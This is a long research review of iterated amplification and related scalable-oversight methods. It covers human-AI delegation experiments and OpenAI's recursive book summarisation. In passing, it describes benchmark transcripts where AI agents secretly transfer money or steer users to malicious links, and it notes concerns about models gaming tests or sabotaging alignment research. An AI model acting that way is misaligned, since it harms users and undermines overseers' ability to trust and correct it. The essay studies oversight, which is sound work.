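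No experiment has settled whether iterated distillation and amplification deserves priority over other ways of supervising AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of AI-assisted fact-checking, lists iterated amplification among the methods that researchers have proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

Competitiveness matters because developers compete with one another. In 2018 Christiano said that this pressure was "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem, but he immediately added that without competition people would still want the benefits of AI quickly, and the problem might be a third as large. If governments could reliably hold every developer to slow, safe methods, researchers could reconsider many approaches that he had ruled out as too expensive. He expected such rules to be hard to enforce within one country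 and much harder between countries.

A method may still be worth having if the aligned systems it produces don't use all the available techniques and computation. Christiano allows that such systems might be good enough to help people in important ways. For example, a system might be poor at most things but very good at proving theorems, and researchers could use it to look for a better safety method.

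### Copies that developers will want anyway

Christiano hopes that developers will use IDA whenever they train a system with deep learning, and that the aligned systems will look basically the same as those they would have trained anyway. Developers would then give up little by choosing the safe method. His main precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* calls a proof of concept for a promising alignment strategy.

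AlphaGo Zero is a weaker precedent for tasks without a reward because, as OpenAI notes, its loop reinforces a training signal that already exists. DeepMind's success shows that developers will use this kind of loop when they can check who won. Many developers now also divide work among sub-agents, which is better evidence that this kind of loop is attractive when no such check exists.

Shah offered a simplified model of how the extra work raises capability. He imagined an agent that answers a question as he would after one day's thought, and an amplification step that doubles the thinking time. After *t* steps, the agent has had 2ᵗ days to think. He said one might hope that 13 steps would let it answer anything another person could answer in a day. Thirteen doublings give 8,192 days, or more than 22 years, which is roughly the other person's age.

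The other person in the exchange then asked why a network that could learn from all this thinking couldn't learn by watching the second person for long enough. Shah replied that it could, but that this would take a lot of resources. A developer can improve a model by giving it more examples or better ones, and amplification provides better ones. Alternating between amplification and training should take far fewer resources than relying on quantity alone. Shah's model also assumes that many short pieces of work can replace years of continuous thought, which is the factored cognition hypothesis.

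If splitting tasks adds little, the extra model calls waste compute, and developers who skip them will outcompete those who make them. Splitting might also help much more with some tasks than with others. Wei Dai worried that this could produce bad combinations of abilities, because designing more destructive weapons may be easier to divide into parts than working out how to keep the peace.

Great success at splitting tasks would create a different problem, because developers who want capable teams of copies can build them without the features that are supposed to make IDA safe. As AlexMennen pointed out about Go, a rise in capability is little evidence of alignment. Some of the safety features also cost extra money, even if developers would pay for the copies anyway. One of Christiano's proposals has several copies do each subtask and check one another, which triples the number of calls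 if there are three copies. Another limits how much information any one copy sees, so that no single input can lead the whole system astray, but this may make some tasks harder.

### Starting before the systems exist

Christiano claimed in 2016 that aligning prosaic AI was already almost as tractable as it would be once such AI existed, because the proposals at the time depended little on details not yet known, such as the exact design of the networks.

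Christiano supported this with a bound on how much productivity researchers lose by starting before they know which design will be built. Suppose that each possible design needs a completely different alignment method and that the most likely design has probability *p*. Researchers who work on that design have probability *p* of having chosen correctly, so knowing the design in advance would make their work at most 1/*p* times as productive. If the best guess has a one in four chance of being right, early work is at least a quarter as productive as work done once the design is known. The calculation leaves out designs that nobody has thought of, but Christiano was discussing prosaic AI, which by definition excludes them.

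For amplification, he suggested in 2017 that it might be easier to study people first than AI systems. A group of people can try to solve a problem in small pieces long before any model can. In *Ought* (2019), Christiano called the organisation Ought one of the most promising projects in AI alignment. He asked readers to help by applying for a developer's job, donating, or taking part in "factored evaluation" experiments, which divide up the work of judging an answer. He disclosed that he was a donor and a board member, so his endorsement was well informed but not independent.

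Such experiments can show whether people are able to divide hard questions and how much time and effort this takes, but they are less informative about safety. Christiano wrote in 2017 that an alignment method should work in the least convenient world, as if nature were an adversary, and that researchers could not establish this by observation alone. A hundred successful trials with volunteers would provide little evidence about whether a rare input could cause a trained model to act against its overseer.

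A drawback of this strict standard is that researchers might spend years trying to guarantee that a system never fails catastrophically, and find neither a method nor a proof that none exists, while the systems people actually build turn out to be reliable enough. A more general argument for waiting is that nobody can predict the tasks or dangers that superhuman AI will bring, so nobody can design for them yet. This argument applies less to IDA than to most methods, because IDA is a way to build up supervision for an unfamiliar task and doesn't depend on a list of dangers. But if early results with people and today's models did not carry over to stronger systems, most of the advantage of starting now would disappear.

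### Why so few people work on it

In 2017, Christiano described amplification as an almost completely empty research area, and he expected it to stay fairly empty until somebody stated the problem more clearly or produced a convincing demonstration. In 2018 he added that increasing technical safety research by 10 per cent would be "incredibly cheap", whereas a comparable change in how people behave would be a huge undertaking. He thought behaviour mattered more to the outcome, but he argued for research because it was easier to increase.

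How much attention this work now gets depends on how broadly one defines it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes scalable oversight, along with other trial-and-error attempts to keep human feedback working, as the leading AI companies' best-guess plan. IDA is a form of scalable oversight, and related methods get attention from well-funded organisations. The full IDA loop, in which people or their stand-ins oversee repeated rounds of training on realistic tasks, gets far less.

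Neglect is a reason to prioritize IDA only if the idea is also good. Few people may work on it because it has been overlooked, or because most researchers have considered it and decided that their time was better spent elsewhere. In 2017, Christiano estimated that there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually train well-intentioned systems as good as the best produced by a major branch of reinforcement learning. That is high for a speculative safety method, but the value of working on IDA still depends on what researchers could achieve by spending the same time on something else.

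### The rivals for the same effort

The main alternatives also try to supervise AI where unaided people can't. They differ in where the training signal comes from and what must be true for that signal to be good.

| Method | Where the signal comes from | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | A person working with several copies of the model answers the question or scores an attempt | People can split the task, and the answers to the parts are enough to answer the whole |
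| Debate | A person judges between two models that argue for opposite answers | A true answer is easier to defend than a false one |
| Recursive reward modelling | A person judges a result with help from assistants, which learned from easier judging tasks | Judging is easier than doing, at every level |
| AI feedback from written principles | A model compares answers with principles that people have written down | The model applies the principles as their writers meant them |
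| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor labels examples, and a stronger model learns from them | The stronger model learns what the labels were aiming at and does not copy their mistakes |
| Automated alignment research | Models do the research on how to supervise models | People can tell good alignment research from bad |

Recursive reward modelling is the method most similar to IDA, and Jain and colleagues also list it among the methods without a realistic evaluation. But researchers have tried a single layer of AI help with judging. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI model that criticises computer code. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

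Debate has had more tests, with mixed results. Jain and colleagues read earlier studies as showing that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a hidden text. Otherwise, on their reading, it helps little, and more rounds of argument don't help. A clever debater may also be able to hide a flaw in an argument too long for anyone to check.

Their own experiment tests several kinds of assistance more realistically. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models gave to real users and had people and an AI system judge whether each sentence was accurate. The AI system broke each sentence into factual claims, searched the web for evidence on each, and combined its verdicts. For a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, it would check separately whether they contain the vitamin and whether they provide a significant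 part of what a person needs.

The AI system agreed with trained fact-checkers on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. Individual paid volunteers agreed with them on 75.1 per cent, and a majority vote of the volunteers did so on 80.6 per cent. But on 280 sentences where the system's confidence was low, its accuracy fell to 60.5 per cent, and the majority vote reached 71.3 per cent. Giving people only those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

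The researchers then compared forms of assistance on the 280 difficult sentences. People working alone without help were right 67.3 per cent of the time. Those who saw two AI arguments, one for each side, were right 64.9 per cent of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. This was a weak version of debate, because the model wasn't trained to argue both sides and participants had about twice as much to read as in the next longest condition. Showing people search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy to 73.3 per cent and was the only form of help that improved it significantly. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than people with no help.

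With this evidence-only help on the difficult sentences, people and AI together reached 91.3 per cent accuracy. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, and some participants had practised in earlier rounds. As participants improved with practice, even the evidence stopped helping.

These results are relevant to IDA as well as its rivals, because an overseer in IDA mostly receives answers from the copies, and answers were the kind of help that misled people when the AI was wrong. IDA might work better if the overseer could ask each copy for its evidence. In IDA's favour, each copy answers only part of the question. A 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited by Jain and colleagues, found that people and AI together are more likely to outperform either alone when the AI does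 subtasks rather than the whole task.

The same results also suggest a limit for AI feedback from written principles, best known from Anthropic's "constitutional AI", which is cheap because models do the rating. The model in this test was checking facts rather than applying principles. It judged most of the sentences better than people did, but it did worse than people on the ones it found difficult, and training on its ratings alone would have meant learning from those errors.

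IDA is meant to strengthen the supervisor, whereas weak-to-strong training uses a weak supervisor and relies on the student to perform better than the supervision it receives. The two can work together, because even an amplified overseer will make mistakes. Möhn's small experiment gives some hope that a student can avoid repeating its overseer's random errors, but not its consistent ones.

### Handing the research to AI

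Automated alignment research competes with IDA in a different way, because it might make the choice among the other methods less important. Carlsmith argues for aiming first at AI systems that can safely do every part of alignment research as well as the best human experts. He reasons that people who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build this lesser system, while the reverse may not hold. Building the lesser system first therefore gives up no possibility of success and may open new ones. He compares this to capabilities research, noting that hardly anyone imagines people building a superintelligence without AI help.

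The plan depends on people being able to evaluate the research. A model might exploit flaws in a test to get a good score without doing the work, or produce work that people don't know how to judge. Human experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. People usually have some evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, but such evidence is harder to get about an AI. Carlsmith also treats deliberate sabotage as a serious possibility and lists more ordinary obstacles, such as too few good examples to train on and too little time to use the systems once they exist.

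Carlsmith's plan is only partly a rival to IDA. Judging conceptual alignment research is a task without a usable reward, so something like IDA might be needed to supervise the automated researchers. Carlsmith would start with empirical research, where experiments give feedback, and have automated researchers improve scalable oversight, among other things. If that works, many automated researchers could run IDA experiments that would take a few people years. Human effort now would then be best spent on whatever is needed to trust those researchers, which may or may not be IDA.

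### What the early proponents did next

Christiano had left OpenAI, where he ran the language model alignment team, by the time Daniel Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast in December 2021. He had moved on to a related problem at the Alignment Research Center, eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report the information it has learned when people can't check the report.

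IDA needs a solution to much the same problem. An overseer who scores a model's proposal has to know what the model is proposing and why, or the model could do something harmful that looks fine. Christiano had earlier hoped that the amplified system, having more computation than the model it was training, would always understand at least as much as the model. Anyone who doubts this will want another way to find out what the model knows. Christiano could therefore have made this move while still believing in amplification, although it suggests he didn't think further experiments on splitting questions were the best use of his own time.

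Ought moved from running experiments with people to building tools for researchers, but it remained interested in supervising small steps. GreaterWrong's index of posts about Ought lists Christiano's appeal for support from July 2019, an account of the relay experiments from July 2020, and "Supervise Process, not Outcomes" from April 2022, by Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller and a co-author who posts as jungofthewon. Supervising small steps suits a research tool because users can inspect the steps between their question and its answer, and language models can do work for which Ought previously had to recruit people.

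Companies now fund some of the work closest to IDA. Jain and colleagues credit the leadership of Google DeepMind's Rater Assist team, which develops AI help for people who rate model outputs, and Deep Cogito sells models trained with a method it calls IDA. The DeepMind study comes close to a single amplification step with real people and a realistic task, but it had no distillation step, in which a new model would learn from the assisted raters' verdicts.

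## What happened when people tackled hard questions in pieces?

Ought tested factored cognition between 2018 and 2020, with people standing in for copies of a model. Each person worked briefly on part of a problem and left written work for others to use.

In the relay experiments, programmers each worked briefly on a mathematical puzzle before passing it to the next person. In the discussion of *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, the July 2020 account of this work, a participant recalled a puzzle about prime numbers that needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime. A programmer could write that check in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

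Factored cognition depends on having many pieces like this one. But someone first had to notice that the puzzle called for a primality test, which takes some understanding of the whole puzzle. Programming also makes work unusually easy to hand over. The next person can run a finished function to see whether it works, but has no such test for a half-finished comparison of two transit designs. One participant wrote that the relay had a lasting effect on how they document their own projects, because good notes let them resume work faster. That suggests some of the difficulty lay in writing for the next person, which people can get better at with practice.

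A commenter observed that single experiments are small data points and asked what larger question the relay was meant to help answer. The reply was that it was meant to show roughly how hard it is to solve problems by "collaborative crowdsourcing". This modest aim makes the relay more an exploration than a test that factored cognition could have failed.

A relay passes a problem along a line of people. Ought also built software for trees of questions and tested whether people could judge an argument one step at a time. An amplified system would have to do this to score long arguments that no single judge had read in full. If this work produced a reliable figure for how much worse people do when they work on a problem in pieces, later researchers have not used it. Two studies from 2026 cite factored cognition as background to their own experiments, but neither quotes a success rate from Ought's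 work with people.

### People as helpers to a model

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested *subtask delegation*, in which a model splits an item into subtasks and passes those it is unsure of to a person. They assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, including factual questions, long stories, very hard exams and transcripts of AI systems that might be deceiving someone. They set one source aside because the model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, got almost everything in it right. On the rest, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of people working without help was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The people were paid raters with some experience of evaluating AI, but they weren't experts in the subjects.

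The researchers tried delegation only on the 191 items where the model's confidence was lowest within each source. GPT-5-mini split each item into subtasks, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. A participant then saw the original question with the whole list of subtasks. Participants had to answer every subtask on which the model's confidence was below 0.8, and they could comment on or overrule the others. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer. On average, an item had nearly nine subtasks, and the participant had to answer fewer than two of them.

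Xu and colleagues used some of the 191 items to tune their methods and reported results on the other 122. The table gives the number of correct answers, calculated from their percentages. The last column also includes items from pilot rounds.

| Source | What an item asks | Items | People alone | With delegation | GPT-5-mini alone | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | A fact that takes several look-ups | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 48.6% |
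| QuALITY | Something about a long story | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | A very hard academic question | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 32.6% |
| BIG-Bench | A reasoning puzzle | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | A graduate-level science question | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 21.2% |
| Hidden Agenda | Is this AI tutor's behaviour suspicious? | 7 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4.0% |
| SHADE-Arena | Is this AI agent's behaviour suspicious? | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2.3% |
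| Web of Lies | Is this AI assistant's behaviour suspicious? | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 12.5% |
| All | | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 | 20.0% |

Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search (two items), 25 on QuALITY (four items) and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam (two items). But over all 122 items, people with delegation did worse than both people without it and the model alone. The comparison with the model alone is the important one for IDA, because the next model would learn from the amplified answers, and these would mostly have taught it to do worse.

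FACTS Search is the best case for splitting questions into pieces. A typical question is to name a politician who joined a BBC council in the same year that two other things happened. Each of those facts can be looked up separately, and the model could often identify which ones it was missing. It passed nearly half the subtasks to people, who could search the web, and the combined answers beat those from either people or the model alone. No other source shows such a gain with people clearly supplying much of what was missing, but this test had only 20 questions.

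People contributed little to the gain on QuALITY. GPT-5-mini sent them one subtask in two hundred, answered the rest itself, and got the same number of questions right as it did without splitting the questions into subtasks. Counting the result as a 25-point rise in human accuracy is therefore misleading. The two successes on Humanity's Last Exam, one on a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the other on the permeability of textiles, are more interesting. Unaided people had no idea where to start on such questions, and the subtasks gave them something specific to look up.

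The losses on GPQA Diamond came from questions that require several kinds of expert knowledge at once, such as reading a spectrum while reasoning about a molecule's symmetry. The one success was on a question about a chemical synthesis that proceeds one reagent at a time. In some failures, the model answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.9, sent nothing to the participant, and was wrong. The researchers always listed the correct option first for GPQA Diamond questions, which may have inflated the scores of people working alone.

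On some logic puzzles from BIG-Bench, the model translated each character's statement into formal logic with complete confidence but left out the step of working out who was lying, which was the actual puzzle. The final call had to do that step without any help from the participant.

### How the question got lost

The study's introduction reports no improvement from delegation on the three deception sources, but delegation did much worse than either alternative in the detailed results. Unaided people got 9 of the 17 items right. GPT-5-mini could usually detect that something was wrong with a conversation when asked the whole question directly, and got 14 right. It got none right when it split the question up and delegated the parts.

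Xu and colleagues read the subtasks to find out why. In one Hidden Agenda transcript, an AI tutor chats about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided this into ten subtasks about gardening topics such as removing weeds, choosing groundcover and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor had a hidden motive. In a SHADE-Arena transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model wrote 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and checking payments, answered them all confidently, and passed none to the participant. Web of Lies went slightly better because the subtasks included checking the false claim that the assistant was promoting. But the two that reached a person were about sources and alternative motives, and neither directly addressed whether the assistant was being deceptive.

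The researchers attribute the failure to the model splitting up the conversation's topic, when the question was about the assistant's behaviour. Suspicious behaviour is harder to divide into parts than a topic is. A link to a gardening site is innocent in most conversations, and it becomes suspicious because of how the assistant steered the user towards it over several turns. Whether every judgement of this kind can be divided in principle is a separate question. The model never tried to divide this one, though it could have started with a subtask as simple as "does the assistant keep pushing the user towards this link?"

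The rule for involving people made the mistake harder to catch. It sent them whatever the model had low confidence in, and its confidence was quite high on weeds and groundcover. That confidence measured how well the model could answer the subtasks it had written, not whether they were the right ones. The participant was therefore less likely to see a bad split into easy questions than a good split into difficult ones. Even for whole questions, the model's confidence on the deception sources was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

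A score of zero on yes-or-no questions is also odd, because roughly a third of the transcripts in the three full sets are honest, and a system that always answered "not suspicious" would normally get some right. Either the 17 items happened to include no honest transcripts, or some of the final answers didn't answer the question. The second seems more likely if the final call was combining ten paragraphs of gardening advice. In that case the exact zero partly reflects how the researchers scored the answers, though the system still failed if it gave gardening advice in reply to a question about deception.

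IDA could fail in the same way. Every copy could answer its subquestion correctly and honestly, and the combined answer could still be wrong because nobody asked the question that mattered. The distillation step would then train a new model on that answer. Checking each copy's work separately would not reveal the problem.

Xu and colleagues suggest using a different prompt for each kind of task, so that a deception item produces subtasks about the assistant's conduct. They would also require one subtask to be the step that determines the final answer, and limit the number of subtasks to five or six, since people lose track of how the pieces fit together when there are many small ones. For deception, they consider having participants read the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, instead of splitting it.

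### A larger test with a better prompt

Several of the same researchers then ran a bigger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight sources, nearly all chosen for their relevance to overseeing AI. Three people rated each item without help, and three rated it with delegation. Another three saw up to three candidate answers from a model, with reasons. The most common answer in each group of three was taken as the committee's answer.

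They changed delegation to try to keep the subtasks tied to the original question. The model, now Google's Gemini 3 Flash, first stated the overall objective and then explained how each subtask served it. It also estimated its confidence differently, by answering each subtask several times and measuring how often the answers agreed. Raters could edit the answers it was confident about and had to supply the others. The model then either split the unresolved parts further or drafted a final answer, and this time the rater reviewed the draft.

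Accuracy on SHADE-Arena did not collapse again. On all 106 transcripts, committees with delegation were right 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 61 per cent for committees without help. The new prompt may not be the reason accuracy held up, because the model, the interface and the choice of items had changed too. The earlier test had used only the six SHADE-Arena items on which its model was least sure.

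For most sources the researchers set aside some questions for tuning. These are the committee results on the remaining 3,163, in per cent:

| Source | What an item asks | People alone | With delegation | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Which statements about a culture are true? | 71.0 | 72.8 | 67.0 |
| SafeAgentBench | Should a household robot do this? | 84.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
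| Attune | Which of two replies did a user prefer? | 46.1 | 44.7 | 48.8 |
| Liar's Bench | Is this message deceptive? | 46.9 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| FACTS Search | A fact that takes several look-ups | 80.4 | 76.7 | 89.2 |
| BBEH-Safety | A reasoning puzzle | 39.9 | 48.3 | 47.1 |
| SHADE-Arena | Is this AI agent's behaviour suspicious? | about 61 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Difference awareness | A legal or medical question about differences between groups | 37.9 | 72.4 | 72.4 |
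| All | | 64.6 | 66.5 | 64.9 |

On these questions, committees with delegation beat Gemini alone by 1.6 points, a gap that chance would not easily explain. Christiano and colleagues argued that even a small improvement gives the next model something to learn from, so this could count as a weak success for amplification. But much of the gain came from having three people vote. Individual raters with delegation beat Gemini on only two of the eight sources, and on neither by a clear margin.

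FACTS Search was the earlier study's success, but here delegation made people slightly less accurate. Part of the reason may be that Xu and colleagues used only questions on which their model was unsure and people alone were right less than half the time. On the wider selection used here, people alone were right 80 per cent of the time and had less to gain. Also, Gemini could search the web when it answered alone but not when it wrote the subtasks.

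One FACTS question shows how a chain of look-ups can go wrong. The task was to name a Danish film director, screenwriter and producer born exactly 24 years after a certain Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a certain Danish film producer. The answer is Nicolas Winding Refn. One of the three unaided raters found him after nearly ten minutes, and Gemini, working alone, also found him. With delegation, each rater started from a fact the model had already filled in, and each fact was about a different person, born in 1909, 1839 or 1863. All three raters ended up with different wrong directors. In one case the model had produced Refn's name in the first round, but its confidence was too low to fill it in, so the rater saw a blank. The second round of subtasks then led away from him.

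### Better on average, worse at catching mistakes

Delegation raised committee accuracy from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent across all 3,957 questions. Nearly half of that rise came from the 120 difference-awareness questions, which are only 3 per cent of the total.

Delegation also changed committee accuracy more than the average suggests. On items that Gemini got wrong when working alone, committee accuracy fell from 36.2 per cent without help to 21.8 per cent with delegation. On items Gemini got right, it rose by 11.5 points. Out of every 1,000 items, Gemini alone gets about 634 right and 366 wrong. Committees got about 132 of those 366 right without help and about 80 with delegation. They therefore corrected about 52 fewer of Gemini's mistakes, but got about 73 more items right where Gemini was already right.

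Shi and colleagues define a quantity for what was lost. Let *A* = 1 when the model answers an item correctly and *H* = 1 when the people do. The *opportunity* is the share of items on which people could correct the model:

Ω = Pr(*H* = 1, *A* = 0)

Someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the model would be right on Pr(*A* = 1) + Ω of the items. Without assistance, this is 63.4 + 13.2, or 76.6 per cent. With delegation, Ω falls to about 8 per cent and the best possible result to about 71.4 per cent. Delegation therefore made people slightly more accurate but reduced what they could add to the model by more than a third.

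This may be a bad trade for a method of oversight. An overseer who agrees with a correct model adds little, because the next model can improve on the current one only through the overseer's corrections. A model may average out an overseer's random errors, as in Möhn's experiment, but errors that the overseer picks up from the model aren't random. The model tends to make them every time, and it would then be trained on answers that confirm them.

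Splitting the task protected people's independence little better than showing them complete answers did. When raters saw complete answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two methods used different models. The 2024 review that Jain and colleagues cited had found that people and AI were more likely to do well together when the AI takes subtasks, but here doing so gave little protection against the AI's mistakes.

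On SafeAgentBench's detailed descriptions of unsafe household tasks, unaided committees correctly refused 89.7 per cent, and committees with delegation refused 84.9 per cent. Delegation also made committees more willing to allow the safe tasks, so overall accuracy barely changed. But a robot that carries out a dangerous instruction may injure someone, which is a more serious error than refusing a harmless chore.

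### How much delegating was there?

Raters often had little left to answer. On CulturalBench, the largest source, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks, and all of them in 86.5 per cent of sessions. Shi and colleagues conclude that raters there mostly reviewed the model's answers. The study gives these figures only for CulturalBench, but its individual cases from other sources show the same pattern.

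In one Attune item, a user worries that writing for streaming audiences has changed the art. One reply engages with the worry and asks a question. The other opens by assuring the user that the concern is valid and common, then uses the same middle and closing paragraphs. The user and all three unaided raters preferred the first reply. Raters with delegation saw a series of questions with answers already filled in, including that the second reply was more empathetic and detailed and that it was better overall. All three chose the second reply. They took between 57 and 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for the unaided raters, so they weren't simply rushing.

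Here the question was on the list of subtasks, but the model had already answered it, so the rater was given a verdict to approve. In the gardening case, the question had been lost in the split, and the rater had no place to give a verdict. The second reply may have been as good, since preferences are a matter of taste and raters didn't see the earlier conversation. But the subtasks made one opinion look like the result of several independent checks.

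There are reasons to be cautious about the size of all these effects. The researchers recruited separate groups for each condition between July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. On SafeAgentBench, 11 people did all the unaided ratings, about 175 each, while 43 people shared the ratings with delegation. Practice alone could make a difference of several points. Small technical choices also mattered. On CulturalBench, the software at first threw out a quarter of the unaided ratings, but almost none of those with delegation, because people had typed their answers in an unexpected format. This accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage there until the researchers corrected it.

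It is harder to explain the loss of corrections by saying that these raters were less careful, because less careful raters would do worse both where the model was right and where it was wrong. These raters did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, as they would if they were relying on it. The researchers sorted items by the answers Gemini gave when working alone, which could differ from those it gave a particular rater, but such differences would tend to weaken the pattern.

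### Who chooses the questions

In both studies the model chose how to split the task, whereas IDA begins with a person doing so. This is the main reason not to treat the results as conclusive about IDA. People worked as assistants to the model, which is almost the reverse of the arrangement Christiano described. A person asked whether a tutor is manipulating a user would be unlikely to start with a subtask about cat deterrents. In the first study, participants could see the original question, but they couldn't add subtasks, and the model wrote the final answer.

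So the gardening failure is weak evidence about what a careful human overseer would do, but better evidence about what happens later in the loop. In the 2018 algorithm, a network that imitates the person does nearly all the splitting. Trained on good human examples, such a network should do better than GPT-5-mini, which had only a prompt. But it would have to preserve the question's purpose at every level of splitting, including on tasks unlike its examples. Even if a person asks a sensible question about a tutor's motives, a copy of the network two levels down may turn it into questions about groundcover.

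The loss of corrections is more worrying for IDA, because it depends less on who splits the question. Delegation was supposed to leave the hard parts to people, but on CulturalBench people mostly got a finished set of answers to check. An overseer in IDA is always in that position, since a copy of the model has already answered every subquestion. Choosing the subquestions might keep the overseer more alert, and it would at least prevent the model from adding a question like "which is better overall?", but neither study tested having the overseer choose them.

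Shi and colleagues suggest two changes that would suit IDA. The first is to show raters the evidence a model has found but not its verdict, which was the only form of help that clearly worked in Jain and colleagues' study. The second is to have raters give their own judgement before they see any advice. An overseer could similarly write down the subquestions and a provisional answer before any copy replies, to record what they thought before the model could influence them.

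## What happened when language models were made to decompose their work?

Researchers had been making language models split up their own work for about five years before the 2026 delegation studies. They hoped this would make answers more accurate and produce steps that a person could check. The experiments found some of each benefit, but in the one that measured both, the method with the most trustworthy steps gave the least accurate answers.

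### Summarising a book from its pieces

The closest early test of IDA on real text came from OpenAI's alignment team, and Christiano was one of the project's two managers. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presented this as a test of alignment methods on outputs that are difficult or slow for people to evaluate. Novels suit this test because researchers can check the results with people who have read the whole book. But that check is slow, since people took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to summarise it.

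GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and the training books averaged over 100,000 words. A simple program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, at chapter breaks where it could. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, which left about 20 second-level summaries. Two more rounds usually reduced these to one. The model's input also included as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as would fit, so that it could follow the story.

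People supplied the training signal at every level without reading the book. Someone judging a second-level summary saw the dozen or so first-level summaries it was based on, and considered whether it covered the important points, was accurate, and made sense on its own. They were told to judge it only against those summaries, not against the part of the book it was supposed to describe. Reading and summarising a whole book took over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. The researchers estimate that the effort spent on 100,000 small judgements and written examples would have covered reading and summarising at most 2,000 books.

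The model first learned to imitate summaries written by people. People then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer. They used reinforcement learning to train the summariser to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the model trained by imitation. The researchers started with the opening passages of books, moved up a level once those summaries looked reasonable, and eventually trained on whole trees. They rewarded each summary separately, so the reward for a first-level summary did not depend on the higher-level summaries built from it.

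The study also provides some evidence on whether to distil by imitation or by reward, at least for single passages. A smaller model did significantly better when trained on 10,000 written summaries plus 10,000 comparisons than on 20,000 written summaries. Comparisons also took about a third as long to collect.

### How mistakes rose through the levels

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15 per cent got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the ones people wrote.

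The whole-book summaries also got much lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level. In a typical tree, a detail has to pass through four summaries to reach the top. If each one had a hypothetical 80 per cent chance of keeping it, the detail would survive only about 41 per cent of the time.

False statements can also survive into higher-level summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A rater one level up, who sees only summaries, has no reason to object when the next summary includes the proposal, and might even mark down one that left it out.

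Some content was lost without any particular mistake. A novel may build up love or resentment through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, so the summary of the whole book misses a main theme. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model still did better on non-fiction. The six non-fiction books were all among the 11 with the highest-rated model summaries, and this may be because their parts make more sense when read alone.

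More training at the upper levels did not solve the problem. Models trained on only the first branch of each tree did about as well as models trained on whole trees, and the last whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers had no good explanation for this and couldn't rule out a bug. They did find that raters agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so the human signal was weakest where the model's earlier mistakes had accumulated. Extra training on the original passages, by contrast, generally improved the summaries one level up.

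In a small side trial, the researchers used the same tree to answer questions about books. They repeated the question at every step and asked the model for an answer or any relevant information. By their own count, the final text correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. This suggests that copies should know what their piece of work is for, as did the gardening transcript, where the question about the tutor's motives disappeared at the first split. The drawback is that the model has to go through the entire book again for each question.

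### Which parts of IDA it had

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. People who hadn't read a book used the model's summaries to judge a summary of it. Those judgements trained the model, and the improved model wrote the summaries for the next round. Unlike the 2018 puzzles, this was amplification with real people and real text.

But a program cut up the text and nobody chose any subquestions, so the experiment can't show whether a person or a model would have split the task well. It also had no full distillation step, which would have trained a model to summarize a whole book in one call. The researchers left this step out because it needed a model that could read far more text at once, and because it would have saved little computation, since most of the computation went into reading the passages. Current models can read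 a whole novel at once, so the first reason largely no longer applies.

The rounds of reinforcement learning didn't build on one another as they would in IDA, either. The researchers considered starting each round from the previous round's model, but found that the summaries became repetitive. At one point the model strongly favoured opening with "[X] reflects", where X was a character. The researchers went back to starting each round from the latest model trained by imitation.

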